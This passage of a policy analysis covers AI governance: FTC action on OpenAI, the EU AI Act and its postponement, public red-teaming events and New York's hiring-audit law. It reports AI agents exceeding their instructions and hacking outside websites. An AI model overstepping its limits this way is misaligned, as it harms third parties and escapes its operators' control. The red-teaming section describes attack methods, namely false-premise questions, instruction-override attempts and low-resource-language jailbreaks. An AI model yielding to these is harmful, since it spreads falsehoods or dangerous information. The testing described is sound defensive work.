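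The FTC was slower, and at one point a CAIDP representative protested to the agency that it had not acknowledged the complaint. CAIDP sent more evidence on 10 July. Three days later the Washington Post reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand, a formal order to supply information, according to Akin's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023). The agency wanted to know whether OpenAI had broken the law on privacy and data security or deceived people about risks of harm, including to their reputations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would cooperate and was confident that it followed the law.

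CAIDP says the demand closely follows its complaint. Their subjects overlap, but the FTC had published its own warnings about exaggerated AI claims and deceptive chatbots in February and March 2023. It could have arrived at similar questions without CAIDP, so the complaint may have prompted the inquiry or only supported it.

CAIDP did not get the halt it requested. In November 2023 it was still urging the FTC to issue an order, and OpenAI kept releasing new models. EPIC, a privacy group, filed another complaint about OpenAI in 2024. CAIDP has not got the rules it requested either. In January 2026 the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in its rulemaking plans, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026).

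The FTC has kept using its power to investigate. The Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported on 30 September that the agency had opened a new inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. The developers had disclosed that some of their AI agents had exceeded their instructions and hacked outside websites. Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026) reported that the agency then subpoenaed both companies. In 2023 CAIDP had argued that consumer protection law could cover the dangers of advanced AI, and the FTC is now applying that law to a danger that sounds much more like those in the Future of Life Institute's letter.

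### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In May 2023, Altman, the head of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, replied that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract people from practices such as data theft and heavy energy use (Goudarzi, 2023).

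This is the bluntest form of the distraction argument, and it combines several claims. One is that people who hear about extinction will worry less about discrimination or fraud. Others are about lawmakers' time, funders' money, or companies' motives. Evidence for or against one of these claims does not settle the others.

The best test so far is of public opinion. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control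 group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. If the distraction argument were right, the same headlines should also have lowered ratings of immediate risks. The table shows how those ratings changed.

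| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
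| Their likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing many hypotheses at once. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05. Only one of the seven results points towards distraction, but it just misses that threshold, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in the third experiment also rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

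An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concluded from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present problems.

Her caution is justified, since reading five headlines once is very different from following months of news coverage. Participants could also give every risk the highest score, whereas a legislative committee has a limited number of hearings, and time spent on extinction leaves less for hiring software. The experiments did not test how lawmakers, editors or funders make such choices. Testing that would require records of hearings, bills and grants from before and after the spring of 2023.

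*Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk came up at the White House, in Downing Street and in the European Parliament before the British government held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. But present harms also got official attention the same week. In his executive order on AI, issued two days before the summit, President Biden promised action on fraud, bias, discrimination and privacy, and CAIDP quoted that passage to the FTC in support of its complaint. It is still unknown whether present harms would have received more attention without the talk of extinction.

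Warnings about extinction may also be too weak to draw much attention away from other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not mobilised the public for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships or mental health. This suggests that the safety groups chose a poor message and that the ethics groups overestimated its power.

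### How far apart the researchers are

Money and talent are harder to study than opinions, but publications give some indication. The conference papers that Roytburg and Miller collected from 2020 to 2025 included 2,874 purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics, so safety research had not pushed ethics out of these venues. However, the counts depend on which conferences the researchers chose, and they exclude work that companies publish themselves and the grants behind any of the research.

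Roytburg and Miller used the same data to measure how many co-authorships it takes to link one researcher to another. They could connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher within five steps. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was modestly higher, at 21.5%.

They also stress how few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields. But the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration comes from the usual structure of research networks, with a few very prolific authors in the middle. It is weak evidence of a split between safety and ethics in particular.

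Co-authorship does not show who reads whom, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge, or what people will sign. Roytburg and Miller count support for the 2023 moratorium as common ground between the fields. That is true of CAIDP's president but hardly of DAIR or AI Now. A policymaker who consulted only one of the two research communities would still probably hear a partial account. Roytburg and Miller say, though they did not measure it, that this has already happened, with international safety reports neglecting bias and UNESCO's ethics recommendation leaving out catastrophic risks.

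### The defenders' reply

The Future of Life Institute denied that it was indifferent to present harms. Its FAQs mention discrimination, misinformation, damage to workers and the concentration of economic power, and cite its support for the EU's AI Act and for FTC action on misleading AI claims. On hype, the institute conceded that it might be wrong about how soon AI would match people at almost any task, but argued that the consequences would be so large that society should prepare anyway.

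The defenders also thought that companies might privately welcome a pause, because each laboratory feared falling behind if it stopped alone and a public commitment from all of them would relieve that pressure. Their precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had suspended some experiments on recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. The comparison is only partly convincing, because most of those biologists worked in universities on public grants, whereas the AI laboratories were competing for customers and investors.

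The length of the pause was also a problem. When critics warned that other countries would catch up, the institute answered that six months was too short for that. But it accepted that the governance measures on its list would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so the pause would end before the rules meant to justify it were in place. The institute replied that the proposal could still build political will.

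Events since then have supported the letter's forecast more than its proposed pause. In 2023 Gebru and colleagues could call the risks of more powerful systems hypothetical. By September 2026 the developers themselves were reporting agents that broke into other people's websites, and the Associated Press reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the industry to slow down. The critics' point about responsibility still applies to these incidents, because companies chose to build the agents.

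### What happened to the pause

No major laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google hardly responded at first, as Meyer (2023) noted in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023, less than four months after signing the letter. Before the end of the year, Google presented a model that it said beat GPT-4 on most standard tests.

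Some of the letter's governance proposals made more progress than the pause. An executive order from President Biden required developers to tell the government about training runs above a set amount of computation, which was close to the tracking the letter had proposed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute tried a different approach. With Encode Justice, a youth organisation, it published a letter asking for three specific US policies to address both present harms and emerging threats. In 2025 it returned to the idea of a halt, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence that would end when certain conditions were met rather than after six months.

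## The EU AI Act: bans on some uses, duties for the rest

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and in 2023 European consumer groups did not want to wait for it. The Act is the most developed case of practical governance. It bans a short list of AI uses and attaches duties to a longer list, but it does not stop anyone from developing AI. More than a hundred civil society organisations spent years trying to get more uses banned and the duties strengthened.

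### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, mostly by what they are for. It bans uses at the top level, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Companies may sell systems at the second level, called high-risk, if the systems meet a set of requirements. Some high-risk systems are for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. Others, covered by Annex I, are part of products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as toys and medical devices. The third level carries only transparency duties, so the maker of a chatbot has to let people know that they are talking to a machine. Makers of all other systems, such as spam filters, have almost no obligations. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models.

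Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. It must manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. The organisation that uses the system, such as an employer or a police force, is called the deployer and has fewer duties. European standards bodies turn the provider's duties into technical specifications, and a provider that follows these specifications is presumed to comply with the law.

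### The joint position of 2021

On 30 November 2021, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, published *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*. Nine other organisations helped draft it, including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decisions. EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) counts 119 organisations backing it besides EDRi, and AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report* later put the total at 123. Few of these were organisations of AI practitioners. The drafters included groups that represent disabled people, undocumented migrants and consumers.

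The Commission's draft already banned some manipulative systems, some social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. The joint statement, which Statewatch reprinted in full, called for five more bans:

- emotion recognition
- biometric categorisation, which sorts people by traits such as ethnicity or gender identity
- systems that infer character or beliefs from a person's body
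- AI that police and courts use to predict crime
- profiling of migrants that restricts the right to seek asylum or makes procedures unfair.

The coalition also wanted the facial recognition ban to cover private companies and recorded footage, without exceptions, and asked for a procedure to add new bans as technology changed. The bans would be permanent, whereas the Algorithmic Justice League had asked Congress for a halt that would end once rules were in place. The European groups considered these uses incompatible with fundamental rights, so greater accuracy would not have satisfied them.

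For the other high-risk systems, they mainly wanted more duties for deployers, because a provider cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use its product. They wanted every deployer to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before using a system and put the results in a public EU database. People affected would have a right to an explanation and to a remedy in court. Public interest organisations could file complaints that regulators would have to investigate.

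Two of the coalition's criticisms became important later. It objected that the Act left political decisions, such as how to reduce bias, to standards bodies it called "opaque private bodies largely dominated by industry actors". It also warned that the Commission expected each country's supervisory authority to need only 1 to 25 full-time staff.

### Demands and results

The EU adopted the Act in 2024. The table compares four of the coalition's demands with the final wording, which the Future of Life Institute publishes at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

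| | Demand in 2021 | Final text | What the law still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police | Ban in public places, without exceptions | Ban in public places, with three exceptions | Searches for missing people and victims of certain crimes; preventing specific threats to life or terrorist attacks; finding suspects in serious crimes |
| Predictive policing | Ban on all AI used by police and courts to predict crime | Ban on predicting that a person will offend based solely on profiling or personality | Forecasts about places; tools that support a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime |
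| Emotion recognition | General ban | Ban in workplaces and education | Medical and safety uses there; use in other settings, including by police and border authorities |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessments | Duty for every deployer of a high-risk system | Duty for public bodies, private firms providing public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | High-risk use without an assessment by most private employers |

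The word "solely" considerably narrows the ban on predictive policing, because a police force that combines a personality profile with other evidence may fall outside it. The impact assessment also lost some of its content. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, deployers must describe the risks and what they will do if harm occurs. In Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), the coalition objected that deployers do not have to judge whether those risks are acceptable, or to prevent them. Police and migration authorities do not have to publish even a summary of their assessments.

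The coalition's harshest criticism was that the Act would help to legalise live facial recognition for the first time in the EU. This is partly right. The Act lists permitted purposes, but police may use the technology only if their country passes a law allowing it, so the ban remains in countries that pass no such law. Countries may also adopt stricter rules. Each use needs approval from a judge or an independent authority, although in urgent cases police may start first and request approval within 24 hours. The coalition's complaint about recorded footage is stronger, because the Act does not ban police from running facial recognition on it.

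The coalition got very little on migration. The Act omits its proposed ban on profiling asylum seekers and exempts systems used solely for national security. European companies may also export systems they cannot sell in the EU.

### How much the campaign changed

Comparing the drafts gives some evidence of the coalition's influence. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), four of the final bans were missing from the Commission's proposal: biometric categorisation, facial recognition databases, emotion recognition and predictive systems aimed at individuals. Three of these had been on the coalition's list. The European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* credits the groups the fund supports with persuading the European Parliament to adopt their positions, but the fund has an interest in presenting its grants as successful.

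Other institutions wanted similar bans, and some had called for them earlier. In June 2021 the EU's two data protection bodies jointly called for a ban on facial recognition in public places and on nearly all emotion recognition. That October, Parliament passed a resolution against some kinds of predictive policing and against private facial recognition databases. The law restricts such databases too, although they were not on the coalition's list of bans. Germany's governing parties had also promised in their coalition agreement to rule out biometric identification in public places, and AlgorithmWatch and other groups wrote to the government urging it to keep that promise. The campaign is therefore one of several causes of the new bans, and its separate effect is hard to measure.

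The coalition has a better claim to have influenced the requirement for impact assessments. The Commission's draft put most duties on providers, and the 2021 statement proposed that deployers carry out an assessment identifying the "categories of individuals and groups likely to be impacted". Article 27 requires almost the same thing in almost the same words. The coalition also says it persuaded lawmakers to make deployers register some high-risk systems, though the final duty applied only to public authorities and those acting for them.

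### Why influence fell at the later stages

The Commission writes the first draft of an EU law. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then each settle a position and negotiate a common text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. Regulators and standards committees later work out much of the detail.

The organisations did best in Parliament. Its members vote in public on amendments that outsiders can read and help to draft, and they answer to voters. *David and Goliath* (2019), a study of lobbying on EU privacy law, notes that Parliament is the only one of the three institutions that citizens elect directly. Biometric Update's *Rights group says EU biometric surveillance still under debate* reports that members voted in June 2023 for a full ban on live biometric surveillance.

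The coalition expected trouble in the trilogues. It appealed to the negotiators in Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues* (2023) as talks began, and a report that CAIDP prepared for the European AI & Society Fund (2023) warned that civil society could lose its gains there. Negotiators reached a deal in December. Access Now's *The EU AI Act* said that Parliament's strong text "fell at the final hurdle". The deal dropped the full ban on live facial recognition and a requirement that deployers consult outsiders, including the people affected, when assessing a system's impact.

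Governments had a direct interest in the outcome because they run the police and border forces that the bans would restrict. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, used internal documents to show how governments had made sure the Act left room for surveillance. Holding the talks in private made this easier, because campaigners cannot respond to wording they have not seen. Haste may also have contributed. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a member of the coalition, concluded that negotiators had finished the Act "in a rush", according to Computer Weekly's *EU’s AI Act fails to protect the rule of law*.

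Companies also benefited from governments' part in the negotiations. In the last months of talks, TIME reported that France, Germany and Italy were pressing for weaker rules on foundation models, the large models that other products are built on. Mistral AI, a French developer, and Aleph Alpha, a German one, had opposed regulating these models.

Standards work is even harder to influence, because it requires engineers who can attend technical meetings for years. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting and helped draft the 2021 statement, takes part in the AI committee. ANEC relies partly on charitable money, including a €118,800 grant to hire technologists and coordinate its positions, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations*. The Act also provides for an Advisory Forum with seats for civil society. CADE's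 *Civil society urges EU AI Office to establish Advisory Forum* reported that 35 organisations and researchers had to ask the EU's AI Office when it would set it up.

Rights groups also competed with other campaigners. *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks* (Fenner, 2026) compares a digital rights group with a newer US-based group that wanted the Act to address existential and systemic risks. Fenner argues that civil society has so little room in EU policymaking that one of these views will probably prevail. The Act addresses both concerns, since it also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

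### The bans in force

The first bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) gives examples in *Prohibited practices*. A call centre may not use webcams and voice analysis to track its workers' anger, and a school may not use AI to monitor pupils' attention. A company also may not collect faces indiscriminately from social media to build a database of billions of images.

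Before the Commission issued guidelines on the bans, rights groups asked it to clearly define the safety exception for emotion recognition. They expected companies to relabel emotion recognition products as health and safety tools, according to Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge priority to human rights in AI Act implementation*.

### The Digital Omnibus

The duties for high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates.

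| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI for nudification and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

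The impact assessments, the reform that the coalition could most plausibly call its own, are among the postponed duties. Five years after they were proposed, they are still not generally required. However, police who want to use live facial recognition must already complete one first under the rules on bans, which now apply.

For some products the delay may amount to a permanent exemption. The Act's high-risk duties do not cover systems already on the market when those duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same model indefinitely without meeting them. Before the Omnibus, it would have had to launch by August 2026 to be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

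The new ban covers "nudification" apps, which produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers may not sell a system designed to produce such images, or one that could foreseeably produce them and lacks adequate safeguards. Users break the rule only if they use a system to produce them. Similar limits apply to AI that generates child sexual abuse material. This ban took less than seven months from political agreement to application, compared with almost fourteen months for the Act's first bans.

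### The organisations' response

Nine organisations, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty International, asked Parliament and the Council to reject the whole package. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), they said that delaying safeguards was "not a neutral administrative choice", because people would face high-risk systems at work, in public services and in policing without the promised protection. They also objected that the Commission had relied on discussions with industry and had not produced a robust impact assessment.

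The organisations also objected to changes unrelated to timing. The Omnibus moves AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and into machinery law, which they said was not designed to deal with bias or the monitoring of workers. It also weakens the duty to train staff in how AI works.

They did help defeat one proposal. Providers may decide that a system meant for a high-risk area is not itself high-risk, and the Commission wanted to stop requiring those that do so to register in the public database. The duty survived, but providers no longer have to publish their reasons. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI* reported that most governments also wanted to keep registration and only France explicitly supported abolishing it.

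EDRi and its partners accepted that nudification does serious harm but criticised the new ban. They feared that its definitions could affect consensual adult material and sex workers, and that it made a deregulatory package look protective. They also said that lawmakers should have used the Act's yearly review of banned practices. This was consistent with the coalition's support since 2021 for a regular procedure for new bans, but waiting for a review would have left nudification apps legal under the Act for longer.

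### The case for delay

Companies had a practical argument for postponement because the technical standards were late and several countries had not set up the authorities that were to supervise the rules. A provider would have had to redesign its product without knowing what counted as compliance, and might have had to redesign it again when the standards arrived. The European Parliament and Council accepted this reasoning, saying that costs could rise so much that the original date was no longer justified. The changes also had a wider political aim. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) traces them to a call by EU leaders to act on two reports about the single market and Europe's competitiveness.

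The argument is strongest for the providers' technical duties. The code of practice for general-purpose models was ready in July 2025, and the rules for those models were not postponed, which suggests that missing guidance was a real reason for the delay to other rules. Missing guidance is a weaker reason to postpone impact assessments, because a public body can work out without a technical standard whom a system might harm, although it needs some information from the provider. Late standards do not explain the machinery exemption, which EDRi attributes to pressure from industry and the German government.

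EDRi and its partners replied that the EU should have issued guidance on time and given regulators enough money. In 2021 the coalition had warned about understaffed authorities and about giving standards bodies too much responsibility. It says industry dominates these bodies, and their lateness later became the justification for the delay. The Act therefore gave companies influence over work that its start date came to depend on, though this does not show that they slowed the work on purpose.

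### Can gradual rules be undone before they apply?

Supporters of a halt could cite the Omnibus as evidence against practical governance, because a law that takes effect in stages gives its opponents years to weaken it before the public sees any benefit. EDRi and its partners, who prefer specific rules to a halt, share this worry and say that implementation has become "a de facto second legislative arena".

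The objection fits the high-risk duties much better than the bans. The bans had been in force for nine months when the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and lawmakers kept them and added more. The bans also needed no technical standards. They probably survived partly because they cost most companies little, so they are an imperfect test of whether early rules last. But halts can be undone too, as when Virginia and New Orleans both loosened their restrictions on police facial recognition within about two years.

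What companies may do while the rules are being written matters more. Slow rule-making would have prolonged the halt under the Algorithmic Justice League's proposed moratorium, but under the AI Act it prolongs the period without protection, because companies may sell high-risk systems before the duties begin. The EU could have required approval before sale from the start, as it does for medicines, but with the standards unfinished, that would have kept useful products off the market as well.

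Companies still have to prepare, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns them not to mistake the Omnibus for a "broad pause on AI regulation". But the new dates may not be final. Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* reports that ten governments, including those of Germany, France and Poland, have called for more realistic deadlines and a clearer division between the Act and machinery law. They may get another opportunity to seek these changes in the Digital Fitness Check, the Commission's wider review of EU technology law.

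## Audits, standards and public testing

The duties that the EU postponed will protect people only if someone can test high-risk AI systems and decide whether they pass. Practitioner-led organisations have offered policymakers this kind of testing as an alternative to a pause, with outsiders examining AI systems while companies continue to sell and use them.

### The public test at DEF CON

In August 2023, Humane Intelligence and its partners AI Village and SeedAI invited visitors at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, to make chatbots misbehave. The exercise was a form of red teaming, a computer security practice in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. AI companies usually did this in private.

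The White House announced the event that May, and its science office helped design it (Mislove, 2023, *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*). Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the eight developers whose models took part. Participants chose tasks from a board like the one on the quiz show Jeopardy. KQED reported that they earned 20 points for getting a model to make a false claim about a historical political figure, and 50 for getting it to show bias against a particular group.

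Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with the models, according to the organisers' summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). They submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. The table gives some of the success rates reported in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses*.

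| What participants tried to obtain | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|
| Faulty mathematics | 76% |
| False geography | 61% |
| False legal information | 45% |
| Overcorrection, such as praise for a minority group but not for the majority | 40% |
| A claim that one group of people is worth less than another | 24% |
| An excuse for a human rights violation | 20% |

Participants were trying to cause errors and chose which attempts to submit, so these figures do not show how often chatbots go wrong in ordinary use. The differences between tasks are more informative. It was much easier to get a chatbot to make a factual mistake than to endorse something vile. Telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, a well-known trick, failed all 580 times. Asking a question with a false premise worked far better. One participant asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's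 biggest iron producer. Qatar is not a significant producer, but the chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore.

Chowdhury, who co-wrote the report on the event, concluded that companies and regulators should worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots confirming users' false beliefs. This advice is useful to regulators, and security specialists testing in private could easily have missed it.

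The test was less useful for holding any one company to account. The published data did not show which company made which model. A ranking would have been unfair anyway, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied finished services with extra filters. Google and Cohere employees were among the report's authors, and the companies saw it before publication, although the authors say they worked independently. The companies also received the data but had no duty to fix anything.

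### Tests with governments

Humane Intelligence next worked with NIST on an online exercise, in which 457 US residents enrolled in autumn 2024. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser invent facts and a film guide reveal endings. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, argue that such exercises correct two faults of in-house testing: companies use their own categories of harm, and their testers are often too alike.

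In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. They found that companies consulted outsiders mainly for commercial reasons, such as making a product more valuable to customers, whereas official guidance recommends consultation as a way to give affected communities more power.

High scorers in the online exercise went on to a conference in Arlington, Virginia, that October. About 40 people took part and found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Meta's Llama model, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when participants asked in Russian or Marathi.

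The government never published the report. A participant confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and noted that the report was due in January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to office. According to The Decoder, sources told WIRED that officials had wanted to avoid a conflict with the new administration. NIST declined to comment, so this explanation depends on people who mostly spoke anonymously. A former NIST employee said that releasing such work had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan that called for the same kind of testing.

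Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, worked with Humane Intelligence to test four models for cultural bias in late 2024, and published the results. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 specialists from nine Asian countries first agreed on the stereotypes that mattered most in each country. They then questioned the models as ordinary users would, in English and in a regional language. Trained annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 responses that the specialists flagged as biased, and 86.1% of the accepted responses took only one prompt. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, were especially effective at drawing out biased answers.

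Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted cases. IMDA took this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but warned that the testers' language skills affected the result. A later online round with 308 participants added 1,887 accepted cases. IMDA planned to turn the data into automated tests because human testing is expensive. It ran the challenge again with more than 80 participants from 14 countries, this time looking for leaks of private data from AI applications, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026).

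Humane Intelligence also worked on a US Defense Department test of medical language models, which one of its collaborators described to public servants in February 2026, according to Future Ethics' *Partnership for Public Service Event*. In all these projects, the organisation relied on the government to recruit participants or persuade companies to take part. In return, as the Arlington report shows, it gave up control over publication, since the sponsor could withhold the findings.

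### How ForHumanity turns a rule into a check

Public testing finds faults, but it does not establish whether a product complies with a law. ForHumanity's volunteers work on that problem by dividing legal requirements into criteria that an auditor can answer with yes or no.

If a law requires only "human oversight" of a hiring tool, an auditor cannot certify compliance because the requirement is too vague. Workable criteria would require the employer to name a person with authority to overrule the tool, train that person, and keep a log of each time they overruled it. The auditor would then ask for the appointment letter, the training record and the log. An employer without the log would fail the audit, even if it had meant to comply.

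ForHumanity borrowed this approach from financial auditing, along with the rule that a firm may not certify a company it has helped prepare for certification. A certificate carries legal weight only if a public authority accepts the criteria behind it. One route is EU data protection law, which allows regulators to approve certification schemes. ForHumanity also takes part in the European standards work that the AI Act relies on. If governments trusted such certificates, they could make them a condition for ending a moratorium.

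Yes-or-no criteria make it harder for an auditor to excuse a client, but they favour whatever a company can document. An overseer who approves every rejection in two seconds could still have a training record and a tidy log. Another criterion, on how long reviews take, would be needed to catch this.

### A submission from Montreal

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute works earlier, while governments are still deciding on the rules. In February 2020, Canada's privacy commissioner invited it to a closed roundtable and asked for written comments on twelve proposals for applying the country's private-sector privacy law to AI. The institute answered all twelve and attached suggestions from Montrealers who had attended its public training workshops.

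That November the commissioner recommended giving people the right to an explanation of automated decisions and the right to contest them. He also wanted the power to issue binding orders and fines. His office had raised explanation and objection in its consultation paper, so the institute at most reinforced ideas the regulator already held. The commissioner could not make law himself. The federal government then introduced two privacy bills, in 2020 and 2022, that both included a duty to explain some automated decisions. Neither passed, because the first died when the government called an election in 2021 and the second when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

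### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test the tools every year for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity. They must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tools.

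The main measure is the impact ratio. To calculate it, the auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the most-selected group. In this invented example, 100 people from each of four groups apply.

| Group | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 46 | 46% | 0.92 |
| Black men | 46 | 46% | 0.92 |
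| Black women | 36 | 36% | 36 ÷ 50 = 0.72 |

As a rule of thumb, US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination that justifies a closer look. Here only Black women fall below 0.8. Comparing all women with all men would give a ratio of 41 ÷ 48, or 0.85, and comparing all Black applicants with all white applicants would give the same result. The law therefore requires figures for combined groups such as Black women, just as the Gender Shades audits had compared four groups of faces.

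The ratio does not measure whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that chose people at random would score close to 1. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because small numbers give unreliable results. This is statistically reasonable, but employers omitted a fifth of the ratios on these grounds, and most of those were for Indigenous groups.

Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio. It allows an employer to use a tool that scores 0.5 if the employer publishes the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply. The city was relying on embarrassment, the threat of lawsuits and applicants' own choices to push employers towards fairer tools.

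### Missing audits

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

*Null Compliance* explains why the data do not prove that 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software when only one needs an audit. Outsiders cannot see how much weight a manager gives a score, so a missing audit may mean that the employer broke the law, was exempt or used no AI. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply.

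The published results were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The Cornell team knew of one employer that had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

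A larger collection a year later showed a similar pattern. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, whereas an industry report suggested that nearly all of them used some kind of hiring software.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints, and 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

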